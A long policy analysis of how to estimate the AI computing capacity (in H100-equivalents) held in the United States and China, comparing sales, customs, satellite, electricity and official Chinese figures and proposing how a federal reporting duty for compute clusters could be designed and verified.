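An analyst can estimate the world's total stock of AI chips with good sales figures from only a few designers, and resale, rental or smuggling doesn't change the total. But sales figures don't show how many chips are in a single country, because a sales record identifies the customer at best, and the customer may install the chips anywhere.

The five large American companies, SpaceXAI and CoreWeave owned about 78% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned about 5%, and smuggled chips made up another 3%. Epoch AI groups the owners of the remaining 14% or so under "Other", mostly dozens of smaller cloud companies. The American share by ownership could therefore be anywhere from about 78% to 92%.

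Some of those smaller owners are certainly foreign. Nvidia said that 15% of its 2025 data center revenue came from "sovereign AI", its label for projects that build up another country's computing capacity, and named customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Bookkeeping errors also end up in the "Other" category. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips there as well as under Oracle, which inflated the world total by about a million H100e.

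Counting chips by territory is harder still, because the large American companies commonly build data centers abroad and Epoch AI's ownership data don't include locations. For example, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which include data centers in Malaysia. All of these GPUs count toward Singapore's total by ownership, but by territory the ones in Malaysia count toward Malaysia's, and the roughly 50,000 missing ones may count toward China's.

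Epoch AI has begun to fill this gap with customs data, because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and the chips then have to cross a border. Its *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) puts the American share at 78% in the first half of 2026. The same article gives China 18% of the world's AI chips, which is nearly twice its share of compute because so many of its chips are weaker models.

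Customs data are a better guide than sales data to how many chips are in each country, but they depend on honest declarations at every border. Analysts would count the missing $3.2 billion of servers in Malaysia if they used Malaysia's export records, but in China if they used China's import records.

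## Comparing the estimates for the same country

Estimates of total US computing capacity based on satellite images, electricity statistics and chip sales differ by millions of H100e. Some of the difference disappears when the estimates use the same date, precision and border, and treat planned sites the same way.

### Making the figures comparable

Two estimates for the same country can differ because they were made at different dates. Epoch AI found that the world's compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, or 27% every three months, so totals from June and September can differ by that much and both be correct. The recorded capacity of a single site can change even faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its site records, Stargate Abilene went from 509,000 to 1,019,000 H100e between 28 October and 1 November 2026. Half of the increase was new capacity,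 and the other half was a revision of the record.

Precision changes most figures by a factor of two. Estimates in H100e usually rest on 8-bit speeds, but China's government publishes 16-bit totals.

Counting compute by location or by ownership makes less difference to the American total. Manufacturers had sold about 38 million H100e worldwide by September 2026, if sales since the end of 2025 followed the growth rate above. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to put 72% of all compute since 2022 in the United States, which gives 27.4 million H100e on American territory. The American share by ownership is somewhere between 78% and 92%, which gives 30 to 35 million.

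Counting planned sites causes the largest errors. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by a data center company, lists 39.7 million H100e in 187 clusters for the United States, about twice what manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. TRG took its data from Epoch AI's cluster dataset, in which Pilz and colleagues had found only 850,000 H100e of working American capacity in March 2025, so the ranking almost certainly includes planned clusters. TRG's power figure of 19.8 GW also suggests this, because it implies about 2,000 H100e per megawatt, which only Rubin chips could reach, and nobody had installed those in 2025.

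Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who also used Epoch AI's data, put planned clusters in a separate chart. They still had to assume a date for small planned clusters that had none, and they chose 2030.

### The United States on 1 September 2026

The table covers computing capacity on American territory, measured at 8-bit precision. It uses September because the site records, the coverage estimate and the worked example for cluster reports all refer to that month.

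| Estimate | Million H100e | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sites only | 13 | chip types at each site |
| Recorded sites, scaled up for coverage | 23.8 | coverage between 30% and 79% gives 13 to 35 |
| Chip sales, running chips | 21.6 | 24.9 if installation takes five weeks, not a quarter |
| Chip sales, all delivered chips | 27.4 | growth since the end of 2025 |
| Electricity | 30 | changing one input at a time gives 19 to 42 |
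| Cluster reports, corrected | 18.3 | capacity below the line; plausible range 15.6 to 21.0 |
| Cluster reports, raw sum | 36.7 | how many owners and tenants report the same cluster |

The sales figure for running chips is based on the assumption that a chip starts operating one quarter after delivery. Epoch AI made the same assumption when it estimated that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were operating.

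The projected 302 TWh of electricity for 2026 implied an average of 26 million H100e over the year. Going by Globaia's monthly series and Epoch AI's total for late November, the recorded sites had about 14% more IT power on 1 September than their 2026 average. Adding 14% gives an electricity-based estimate of about 30 million H100e for that date.

#### Why the site figures are so far apart

The 10.8 million H100e that separate the two site figures are in places that Epoch AI has not recorded, partly because it sets a minimum size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives this minimum as roughly 100 MW of IT power once a site is complete. A B200 cluster reaches the reporting threshold at 42 MW, so some owners would have had to report clusters that outsiders mostly don't look for.

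#### Why sales and scaled-up sites nearly agree

The two estimates differ by only 2.2 million H100e. About one million of that comes from the American share, which is 75% in the site calculation and 72% in the sales calculation. The rest comes from the world total, which is 31.7 million in the site calculation and 30 million in the sales calculation. Both world totals come from Epoch AI's sales estimates, so the agreement is less impressive than it would be if they had different origins.

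#### Why the electricity figure is higher

The electricity estimate is 8.4 million H100e above the sales estimate, and about half of this gap comes from treating every chip as a B200. The recorded sites averaged 1,050 H100e per megawatt in September, compared with 1,210 for a B200. Using the sites' average lowers the electricity estimate from 30 million to 26 million H100e. The rest of the gap would close if AI accounted for 42% of data center electricity instead of the assumed 50%, and nobody knows the share that precisely.

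Power is a better measure than H100e for this comparison because it doesn't depend on the chip mix. The electricity calculation implies about 24.6 GW of installed AI IT power in the United States on 1 September. The recorded sites had 13.3 GW worldwide, and adjusting that for the same coverage and American share gives 22.6 GW. The two estimates differ by 9%, compared with 26% in H100e. The difference may be even smaller, because unrecorded sites probably have older chips that need more power for the same compute.

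#### Why the reports would fall in between

Corrected cluster reports would total 5.5 million H100e less than the scaled-up site estimate, because owners of clusters below the reporting threshold don't report. The raw sum of 36.7 million is higher than every other figure in the table because it includes duplicates and planned clusters. About half of the compute in that sum was counted in error, so an official who compared it with an electricity estimate of 30 million might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the electricity statistics had missed something.

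### How much the sources depend on one another

Agreement between two estimates is good evidence only if they could have disagreed. Most of the figures above share inputs.

Epoch AI measures the coverage of its site records against its own estimate of chip sales, and scaling the sites up by that coverage undoes the division:

coverage = recorded compute ÷ world total from chip sales

scaled-up total = recorded compute ÷ coverage = world total from chip sales

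The number of sites Epoch AI recorded doesn't affect the scaled-up total. If Epoch AI had recorded half as many, coverage would have been 22% and the total would have been the same. If the sales estimate is 10% too high, the true coverage is 48% and the scaled-up total is also 10% too high, so the total and the sales estimate still agree.

The site estimates also depend on sales data, because analysts infer the chips at most sites from what the owner was buying. A mistake about the owner's purchases can therefore make its site estimates wrong too. On 6 November 2026, for example, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's campus at Wuhu, in eastern China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, although its power estimate hardly changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had assumed the campus held about 100,000 Ascend 910C chips, and now assumes a mix that includes 83,600 H20s and 33,300 of the older 910B.

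Some ownership estimates also depend on site records. Epoch AI takes the number of chips that xAI owns from these records, and it uses the sites where Amazon runs its Trainium chips to set a minimum for Amazon's total. Epoch AI says that it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data when it infers chips at sites, which prevents an estimate from confirming itself. The site and sales estimates are still not independent, because most chips come from Nvidia, and for those chips the sales estimates inform the ownership estimates, which in turn inform the site estimates.

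The electricity estimate is not fully independent of this system, because it shares at least one source, the research firm Omdia. Berkeley Lab gets some of its shipment data from Omdia. To divide Nvidia's sales among buyers, Epoch AI uses Omdia's estimate that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000. If Omdia overstated shipments, Berkeley Lab's electricity total would be too high, and the purchases that Epoch AI attributes to the largest American companies might be too. Epoch AI's world total would be less affected, since it comes from Nvidia's revenue.

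The electricity row in the table is also partly an Epoch AI estimate, because the 70% load factor and the compute per megawatt used to convert electricity to H100e both come from Epoch AI's site records.

A few checks don't share these inputs. Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling towers without knowing anything about chip sales. Nvidia reported from its own books that it had shipped 7 million chips of its two latest generations by October 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate was within about 8% of that figure. CoreWeave's revenue was consistent with the number of chips Epoch AI thought it owned. These checks support the estimates for Nvidia's chips, which were over 60% of the world's stock, but none of them measures how much of that stock is in the United States.

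### Errors that cluster reports would catch

An owner knows which chips it has bought, so a report with the chip type and number would be free of the errors at Wuhu. It would also remove four errors that sites and sales share:

- **Average prices.** If Epoch AI's price for a chip is too low, its sales total is too high and its coverage too low. An owner doesn't need a price to count its chips.
- **Installation time.** Both methods usually assume a quarter. Owners could give the date on which a cluster started running, although BIS would have had to ask for it.
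- **Partly filled buildings.** Analysts often assume that an owner has used the full power of a finished building.
- **Division among buyers.** Epoch AI gives Amazon and Google the same share of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue, about 9% each, partly for lack of recent evidence about either company. Two reports would replace that assumption with real numbers.

Amazon's report would probably be the most useful, because Epoch AI is least confident in its estimates of Amazon's Trainium chips and has no cooling model for Amazon's standard buildings.

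The sum of the reports would set a firm lower limit on national capacity. If corrected reports came to 26 million H100e of running capacity in the United States, the sales estimate of 21.6 million would be too low. The coverage estimate would also be wrong, because clusters above the reporting threshold can't have more capacity than the whole country. A sum of 13 million would be much harder to interpret. Either the sales estimate is too high, or smaller sites have a larger share of the stock than expected, or some owners have not reported.

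Cluster reports would not fix every error in the other sources. If BIS didn't specify a precision, the owners' figures would be less comparable with one another than Epoch AI's, because Epoch AI applies one rule to every site.

### China's official totals

China is a useful comparison because its government publishes a national total for "intelligent computing capacity" (智能算力), meaning computing capacity for AI as opposed to general-purpose servers. The total is given in EFLOPS, another way of writing exaFLOP/s. The figures come from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which supervises telecommunications and manufacturing, and from the National Data Administration.

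The totals use 16-bit precision, at which an H100 performs 0.99 petaFLOP/s without sparsity, so one EFLOPS is about 1,010 H100e. Most AI chips run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed gives nearly the same result as Epoch AI's 8-bit method. An analyst who mistook the totals for 8-bit figures would get half as many H100e.

| Date | Official total (EFLOPS) | Million H100e | Source |
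|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 | MIIT |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 | MIIT and the National Data Administration |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 | MIIT |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 | government press conference |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | 2.48 | National Data Administration |

The June 2025 figure comes from Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025). It has no stated precision, but it must be a 16-bit figure, because Xinhua (2026) reported that 16-bit capacity had risen 177% to 2,185 EFLOPS a year later, which matches a starting figure of 788. For the end of 2025, Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) quotes an MIIT vice minister, and Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, summarizes the National Data Administration's annual report. Both give 1,590 EFLOPS, presumably because the agencies share their data. The March figure is from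 Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

#### How officials collect the figure

The announcements give totals without a list of sites or a survey method. 0dev's *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, an unofficial English summary, offers the best clue to the method. It reports that 1.45 million of the 2.45 million PFLOPS in July 2026 had been integrated nationally. If this means that a national system can monitor those machines directly, officials must learn about the other 41% in some other way, such as through reports from provinces or operators.

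The figures could therefore combine direct measurements with totals that local officials submit. The total rose by about 100 EFLOPS a month in the first half of 2026 and then by 265 EFLOPS in July alone. This jump may mean that the National Data Administration counts more sites than MIIT, although the end-2025 figures don't show such a difference.

City totals allow only a rough check. Lian (2026) reported that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, had over 125,000 PFLOPS, 96% of it for AI. The AI portion is about 121,000 H100e if the figure is for 16-bit precision, or 61,000 if it is for 8-bit. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Horinger campus in Hohhot had 41,000 H100e running in May 2026, which would be about a third of the city's AI capacity at 16 bits or two-thirds at 8 bits. Either share is possible, so this doesn't show which precision Hohhot used.

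#### Comparing the total with outside estimates

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the most detailed outside estimate, 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The article is undated, but its data mostly run to the end of 2025, when the official total was 1.61 million. The components are:

- 0.46 million in legally imported chips
- 0.45 million in smuggled chips
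- 0.90 million in Chinese-made chips, mostly from Huawei
- 1.03 million that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad

Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is 1.82 million H100e, only 13% more than the official one. Epoch AI's estimates are similar. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, and adding 0.66 million smuggled H100e brings their total to about 1.7 million. Epoch AI's customs estimate puts China's share of the world's compute since 2022 at about 10%. If that share also held at the end of 2025, China had 2.0 million H100e in delivered chips, of which 1.6 million were running.

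This agreement is weaker confirmation of the official total than it looks, because the estimates are not all independent. ChinaTalk took its numbers for legal imports and Huawei chips from Epoch AI, and these make up 64% of its total inside China. The official total seems to be independent of Epoch AI, so its agreement with the other estimates is stronger evidence than their agreement with one another.

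ChinaTalk also published an estimate by Nick Corvino, who worked backward from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. He too arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, and the two authors say they compared notes only after finishing. The agreement is a good check on how much compute China uses, including rented machines, but it can't confirm the official figure for machines inside the country. ChinaTalk is confident of its total only to within an order of magnitude.

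#### Why the figures differ

If the official total covers only machines in China, the largest part of the difference between 1.61 and 2.8 million H100e comes from what each total counts. Nobody knows how much capacity Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates 0.6 to 1.8 million H100e, while *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post from May 2026, gives bounds of 0.67 and 9 million. Its author says that cloud providers don't share such figures with the public or, as far as the author knows, with the US government.

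The remaining 0.2 million has several possible explanations, and they don't all point in the same direction.

Officials may count chips only once they are running, while ChinaTalk counts chips that Chinese companies have acquired, including any not yet installed and any that have since failed. A delay of a few weeks between acquiring chips and running them would be enough to explain the whole gap.

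Operators may also leave smuggled chips undeclared. If they declared none, the official total should match the sum of legal imports and Chinese-made chips, which is 1.37 million H100e. The official total is 0.24 million higher, so either operators declared about half of the smuggled chips or the official figure is too high for another reason.

The total could be too high because local governments want to show investors and Beijing that they have built large computing centers. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by CAICT, a research institute under MIIT, found that the use of AI computing centers varied widely, and singled out centers that local governments or state-owned investors had built. A mostly idle center still adds its full peak to the total, which isn't an error because the total measures capacity. But if an official counted a half-empty building at its planned size, the total would include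 chips that don't exist.

The growth of the official series is harder to reconcile with outside estimates than its level. It doubled in the second half of 2025, an increase of 0.81 million H100e. On outside estimates, new chips can only just account for that:

- Huawei made at most about 0.56 million H100e in 2025, and two-thirds of that is 0.37 million.
- Smugglers brought in about 0.31 million in 2025, according to ChinaTalk, and two-thirds of that is 0.21 million.
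- Other Chinese chipmakers had sold about 0.2 million in total, and half of that is 0.1 million.

The sum is about 0.68 million, even if we generously assume that two-thirds of the year's supply arrived in the second half. The simplest explanation for the difference is that officials were counting some older centers for the first time. H20 chips could also make up the difference if their owners installed them late. ChinaTalk estimates that China had bought 0.22 million H100e of H20s by April 2025, when sales stopped. Smuggling may also have been higher than the central estimate.

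China's official total grew 2.8 times between June 2025 and June 2026, slightly faster than the world total. But Epoch AI found that Chinese companies' share of the world's compute had been falling, and it expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. New legal imports of Nvidia's H200 could explain faster growth in 2026, since Chinese orders were pending when ChinaTalk wrote. If those imports did not arrive, the official series probably rose partly because its coverage improved, which would make it a better guide to the level of China's stock than to its growth.

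#### What the total leaves out

A published total doesn't show who owns the capacity or how much of it could work on one training run. According to the National Data Administration's report, China had 42 clusters with at least 10,000 AI chips at the end of 2025. Ten thousand Ascend 910Cs are about 7,700 H100e, or 15% of the 10^20 threshold at 8 bits. If all 42 clusters were that size, together they would make up a fifth of the official total. Either many of them are much larger, or most of China's capacity is in centers that a threshold of 10^20 would miss.

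Outside analysts can't tell which of these is right. Epoch AI and Globaia list a combined 214,000 H100e at Horinger, Wuhu, Zhangbei and a site at Ulanqab in early November 2026, less than a tenth of the official total for July. Globaia warns that China is underrepresented because analysts can't verify more sites from open sources. The Federal Reserve calls its Chinese figures, which also come from Epoch AI, lower bounds.

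### What each source can provide

The table compares the sources by the questions a government might ask about a cluster or a country. The column on cluster reports describes BIS's 2024 proposal.

| | Cluster reports | Images and permits | Electricity statistics | Chip sales and customs | China's official totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | only if BIS asks | exact site | country or region | country, from customs records | country, some cities |
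| Owner | the reporting company, if it isn't a tenant | usually, sometimes a guess | no | largest buyers | no |
| User | only if the tenant reports | often a guess | no | estimates for five large developers | no |
| Capacity | owner's own figure, if BIS asks; precision unstated | inferred from power and likely chips | inferred from AI share, load and chip mix | inferred from revenue and prices | total at 16 bits |
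| Network | owner decides which machines form a cluster | no | no | no | number of clusters with 10,000 chips |
| Plans | six months ahead | two to three years ahead, once construction starts | projections of total use | no | no |
| Delay | up to a quarter, plus 30 days for answers | days to months | one to two years | weeks after each quarter, often before installation | three to eight weeks |
| Typical error | factor of 2 or more if the precision is unclear; nothing below the line | factor of 1.4 for a site's power, up to 2.5 for compute if the chips are wrong | factor of 1.6 to 1.7 from each of three inputs | factor of 1.5 for one chip type in one quarter; about 8% for Nvidia's total | unknown; up to 20% below outside estimates for the end of 2025 |

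## Writing a duty that would measure the stock

BIS designed its 2024 proposal to find companies that could train very large models. A duty to measure the national stock would instead aim to cover most of the country's compute while requiring reports from as few companies as possible. Several rules and bills from 2025 and 2026 contain parts of such a duty, but none would produce a figure for American compute.

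### Where to set the threshold

Section 4.2(b) of Biden's order told the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. No update seems to have taken effect in the almost 15 months before Trump revoked the order. BIS came closest in September 2024, when it proposed raising the network speed threshold and dropping the single-datacenter condition. It wrote in the Federal Register that it expected to revise the conditions again as technology advanced, but it kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second.

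The table compares five possible thresholds, using the estimate of 23.8 million H100e for the American stock in September 2026.

| Threshold | Size today | US facilities covered | Share of US compute | Effect of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 OP/s per site, 8 bits | 50,500 H100e | 52 recorded, perhaps 100 in all | 66–88% | covers more each year |
| 10^20 OP/s per site, 16 bits | about 101,000 H100e | 39 recorded | 50–73% | same, about a year later |
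| 1% of the largest site | 14,750 H100e | perhaps 200 | about 88% | covers less as the record grows |
| 50 MW of facility power | about 50,000 H100e with B200s | about the same as the first row | about the same as the first row | fairly stable |
| 10^20 OP/s across a company's sites, 8 bits | 50,500 H100e in total | every site of at least 10 companies | at least 85%, by ownership | slowly adds companies |

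Most of these figures are rough. The count of 100 facilities in the first row is based on the assumption that unrecorded sites above the threshold hold 5.4 million H100e, at about 100,000 each. In the second row, the lower share applies if no unrecorded site reaches 101,000 H100e, and the higher share applies if all 5.4 million are in sites that do. The third row is based on the assumption that half of the compute below the 10^20 threshold is in sites of about 25,000 H100e.

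A fixed threshold measures the stock better each year, because more ordinary sites pass it. Sites of 20 to 30 MW will start to count in 2027, when Rubin chips reach smaller buyers. The number of reporting companies will also grow, and by about 2028 officials would probably want to raise the threshold to exempt the smaller ones. Any increase would break the series. Moving from the 8-bit to the 16-bit reading today would remove 13 recorded American sites and about a million H100e from the total, even though the chips would still be in use. Officials could link the old and new series by publishing the total under both thresholds for one quarter.

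Pilz and colleagues used a relative threshold of 1% of the leading system, which suits a survey of the top of the market but would work badly in a law. Owners would have to know the size of somebody else's cluster to tell whether they had to report their own. Epoch AI's revision of its Colossus 2 estimate in late November would have moved the threshold from about 11,100 to 14,750 H100e within three days. The government could set the threshold from owners' reports, but anyone could then multiply the threshold by 100 and learn the confidential capacity of the largest site. A relative threshold would also rise too fast. The record cluster size grows about twice as fast as the size of the median new large site, and if both trends continued, the median new site would no longer have to report in a little over three years.

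#### Power

A threshold in megawatts avoids the argument about precision, and an operator can check it against a utility bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a House bill of June 2026 with such a threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act would cover any facility or connected group of facilities that houses AI infrastructure and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW.

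That is roughly what a B200 cluster at the 10^20 threshold needs, so the bill would cover nearly all the sites in the first row. It would also cover Microsoft's SAT14 in San Antonio, which is below the 8-bit threshold but probably needs around 57 MW at peak.

If small sites get new chips about as quickly as large ones, the share of compute at sites above 50 MW depends on site size, not chip speed. A power threshold is therefore a good way to choose who reports for a national total, but a poor way to identify who could train a large model, because the same power runs more than twice as much compute on Rubins as on B200s. Operators would still have to report their chips, but the bill asks only about environmental effects.

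Another House bill, the POWER Act, has a threshold of 100 MW. A B200 site of that size has about 100,000 H100e, so the threshold is close to the 16-bit reading of the order. But according to Texas Scorecard's *Rep. Roy Files Legislation To Track Data Center Water and Energy Use*, the bill would cover only data centers that receive federal support or faster permits under a 2025 executive order, so its reports would not give a national total.

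#### A company's total

The best threshold for measuring a national total is probably one that applies to all of a company's chips combined. The three recorded American sites that will stay below the 8-bit threshold belong to SpaceXAI, CoreWeave and Microsoft, and each would have to report anyway because of its other sites. A company-wide threshold would also cover Amazon's standard buildings, whatever their individual size.

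According to ownership estimates for the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceXAI and CoreWeave had at least 85% of American-owned compute. The 10 to 14 companies with a recorded American site above the threshold would qualify automatically, and the other new reporters would be companies with many small sites.

The threshold would keep excluding small businesses for several years. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave's Norwegian cluster, which is almost exactly at 10^20 OP/s, cost $1.6 billion. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the cost of a given amount of performance fell by about a quarter each year. If that continued, a company would still have to spend about $700 million in 2029 to reach the threshold.

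Once a company qualifies, it should list all its sites above some low minimum. The 1 MW in EIA's proposed survey would do.

#### A unit that specifies the precision

BIS already has a unit that removes much of the ambiguity in the 2023 order. Its export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits it is half as fast, but each operation counts double, so the result is the same. The order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, measured at 8 bits, is 800 million TPP.

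A rule that uses TPP has to specify that the highest figure counts, because a B300 scores 40,000 at 8 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits. The 18,400 B300s that Firmus contracted for in Melbourne would then total 1.1 billion TPP, well above the threshold, whereas an 8-bit count in OP/s leaves them just below it.

BIS applied total processing performance (TPP) to whole data centers in an export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, or 1.5% of the 10^20 threshold. BIS seems willing to regulate far smaller amounts of compute when the customers are based in these countries.

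### Who reports, and what

To avoid counting chips twice, their owner should report them, and the duty should extend to the companies that the owner controls. BIS's 2024 proposal covered foreign branches, but it was unclear whether it covered foreign subsidiaries. In its November 2026 rule, the bureau looked at where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, an approach that would have closed this gap.

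The same rule contains the closest thing now in force to a report on American chips abroad. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and "certain reporting requirements are met" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The exporter would therefore report new chips sent to Oracle's probable site on Batam in Indonesia, even if a local subsidiary received them. The reports cover only new shipments, so they would show additions in the five countries but not the chips already there.

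The duty needs a separate clause, based on location, to cover foreign companies that hold chips in the United States. A landlord that rents out 40 MW of data center space knows its tenant's name, so officials could look for missing reports by comparing a list of tenants with the list of companies that reported.

Congress is considering a similar idea for other reasons. The Data Center Oversight Act, introduced by Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia, would have EIA collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centers, including who owns them (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). The bill would not require data on what chips they hold.

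#### Users

A duty on owners doesn't show who uses the chips, unless owners must also name any customer with sole use of a cluster. Officials could go further, as in the November 2026 rule, which adds up the compute that a Chinese customer receives across "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as one system. That definition is clearer than the "data center networking" in the 2024 proposal. But if it were applied to a whole cloud company, it could count all the company's sites as one cluster, so it would be better for a national form to list each site separately and then record which sites have such links.

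Before this rule, officials had little reason to collect figures on rented compute. BIS had held since 2009 that export controls didn't cover cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centers that already provide Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount must now get a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or they may face export restrictions.

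The applications could give the Commerce Department its first direct evidence of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. Outside estimates range from 0.6 million to 9 million H100 equivalents. The evidence would be incomplete, because BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems. Some operators may also not apply, because several of the bureau's claims about earlier rental deals are open to challenge, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

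#### Model developers

Some recent bills apply to companies that train models. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a June discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, covers developers that have over $50 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its table of contents has no section on reporting clusters. Policy Soup's *H.R. 9477* (2026) lists a Republican bill, then in committee, that would require certain model developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce.

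As a measure of the national total, a duty of this kind would have the same flaw as the January 2024 survey. CoreWeave and Nebius rent out tens of thousands of chips, but neither would have to report them unless it also trained a very large model.

#### Estimates in place of reports

The United States can't make owners in China report, so two proposals from 2026 would have American officials estimate the stock. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) would require assessments of chips from Huawei and Cambricon, including their total processing power and their speeds for integer and floating-point operations. An April draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would call for an estimate of all AI hardware in a "country of concern" or owned or controlled by an entity of concern.

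The House draft combines a count by territory with a count by ownership, so it would include a Chinese company's chips in Malaysia. It would leave out most chips that Chinese companies rent, which ChinaTalk puts at over a third of the compute available to them. The draft also measures hardware by processing power, memory and the speed of the connections between chips. If American owners reported the same three measures, officials could compare the two countries without converting between different measures.

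### How often

BIS wanted notices every quarter. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, asked for reports once or twice a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for one a year, arguing that BIS had not justified a quarterly schedule.

The stock is growing fast enough to justify reporting more than once a year. At the recent rate of 2.6 times a year, the country would have 2.6 times the last published total just before the next annual report came out. With two reports a year it would have 1.6 times the last total, and with quarterly reports about 1.3 times. An annual figure would be good enough for a historical record, but for an official setting export caps it would be badly out of date for most of the year.

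The industry groups have a better case against the procedure. Under the proposed rule, the deadlines for answers, corrections and clarifications added up to 51 days after the notice, plus the time BIS took to write its questions. For a capacity figure, BIS could have published a fixed form in advance and asked companies to submit it on the notice date.

The form could be short. For each site, the owner would give the address, the type and number of chips, and any customer with sole use of the cluster. Running, planned and retired chips would go in separate columns. An annual version could add details that change slowly, such as network links between sites.

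### Checking the reports

The Defense Production Act gives the government power to check reports. As quoted in the Federal Register, it allows the president to "make such inspection of the books, records, and other writings, premises or property" as is needed to administer the Act, and to take sworn testimony. But BIS's proposed reporting rule included no procedure for audits or inspections.

#### Sales records

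Records from chip sellers are probably the best check, because a handful of companies design most of the world's AI chips. Each company would list its deliveries by buyer, chip type and month. The Bureau of Industry and Security took a small step in this direction in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on selling some advanced chips to China and reportedly requires exporters to state how many units they shipped within the United States.

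Seller records would also show how much compute the owners' reports had missed. The September 2026 estimates give an idea of the calculation:

- Sellers had delivered about 27.4 million H100e to the United States.
- Owners of sites above the 10^20 threshold would have reported about 18.3 million, which leaves 9.1 million.
- About 5.8 million of those were probably still waiting for installation.
- The remaining 3.3 million would be in small sites, or with owners who had failed to report.

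With real data, officials could look up who had bought the missing chips and ask those buyers. Resale would complicate this, since the first buyer is often a server assembler. Google and Amazon design chips for their own use, so each company would supply both the chip records and the cluster reports. For Google's TPUs, Broadcom's delivery records could serve as an outside source.

#### Images, permits and inspections

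Satellite images and permits can expose exaggerated reports, because a site's power limits its compute. At 42 MW of IT power, even Nvidia's best case for Rubin gives about 150,000 H100e, so a higher claim would be wrong or would include chips that weren't running.

Inspectors could check the number of chips by counting racks. At 72 chips to a rack, 20,000 B200s fill about 278 racks, which one person can count in an afternoon. Inspectors would not need to visit every site. If five of the 52 recorded American sites had misstated their capacity, visiting ten sites at random would find at least one of the five about two-thirds of the time. They should still visit the largest sites every year, because a 20% error at Colossus 2 amounts to nearly six clusters at the reporting threshold.

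Congress has been negotiating a related requirement, the Chip Security Act, as part of the annual defense bill. It would require a security mechanism for advanced chips in foreign countries, and the options include periodic on-site audits or inventories. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections need not be random, so owners could move chips before an inspector arrived. This is a serious problem for catching smugglers, but it matters less for measuring a large cluster, because moving hundreds of racks out of a building and back would be slow and hard to hide.

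Another option in the bill is to have chips confirm their location by answering signals. The Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment supporting the 2024 proposal, recommended such mechanisms as a second source for checking reports. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, writes that US policymakers increasingly see location checks as a good way to detect smuggling. But the Chip Security Act covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it could help confirm a report on CoreWeave's Norwegian cluster but not one on a cluster in Texas.

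Employees and contractors may know about clusters that never appear in any report. An electrician who has wired a 50 MW building, for example, is a more useful source than most satellite images. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, suggested a voluntary channel for company staff and third parties.

### Penalties

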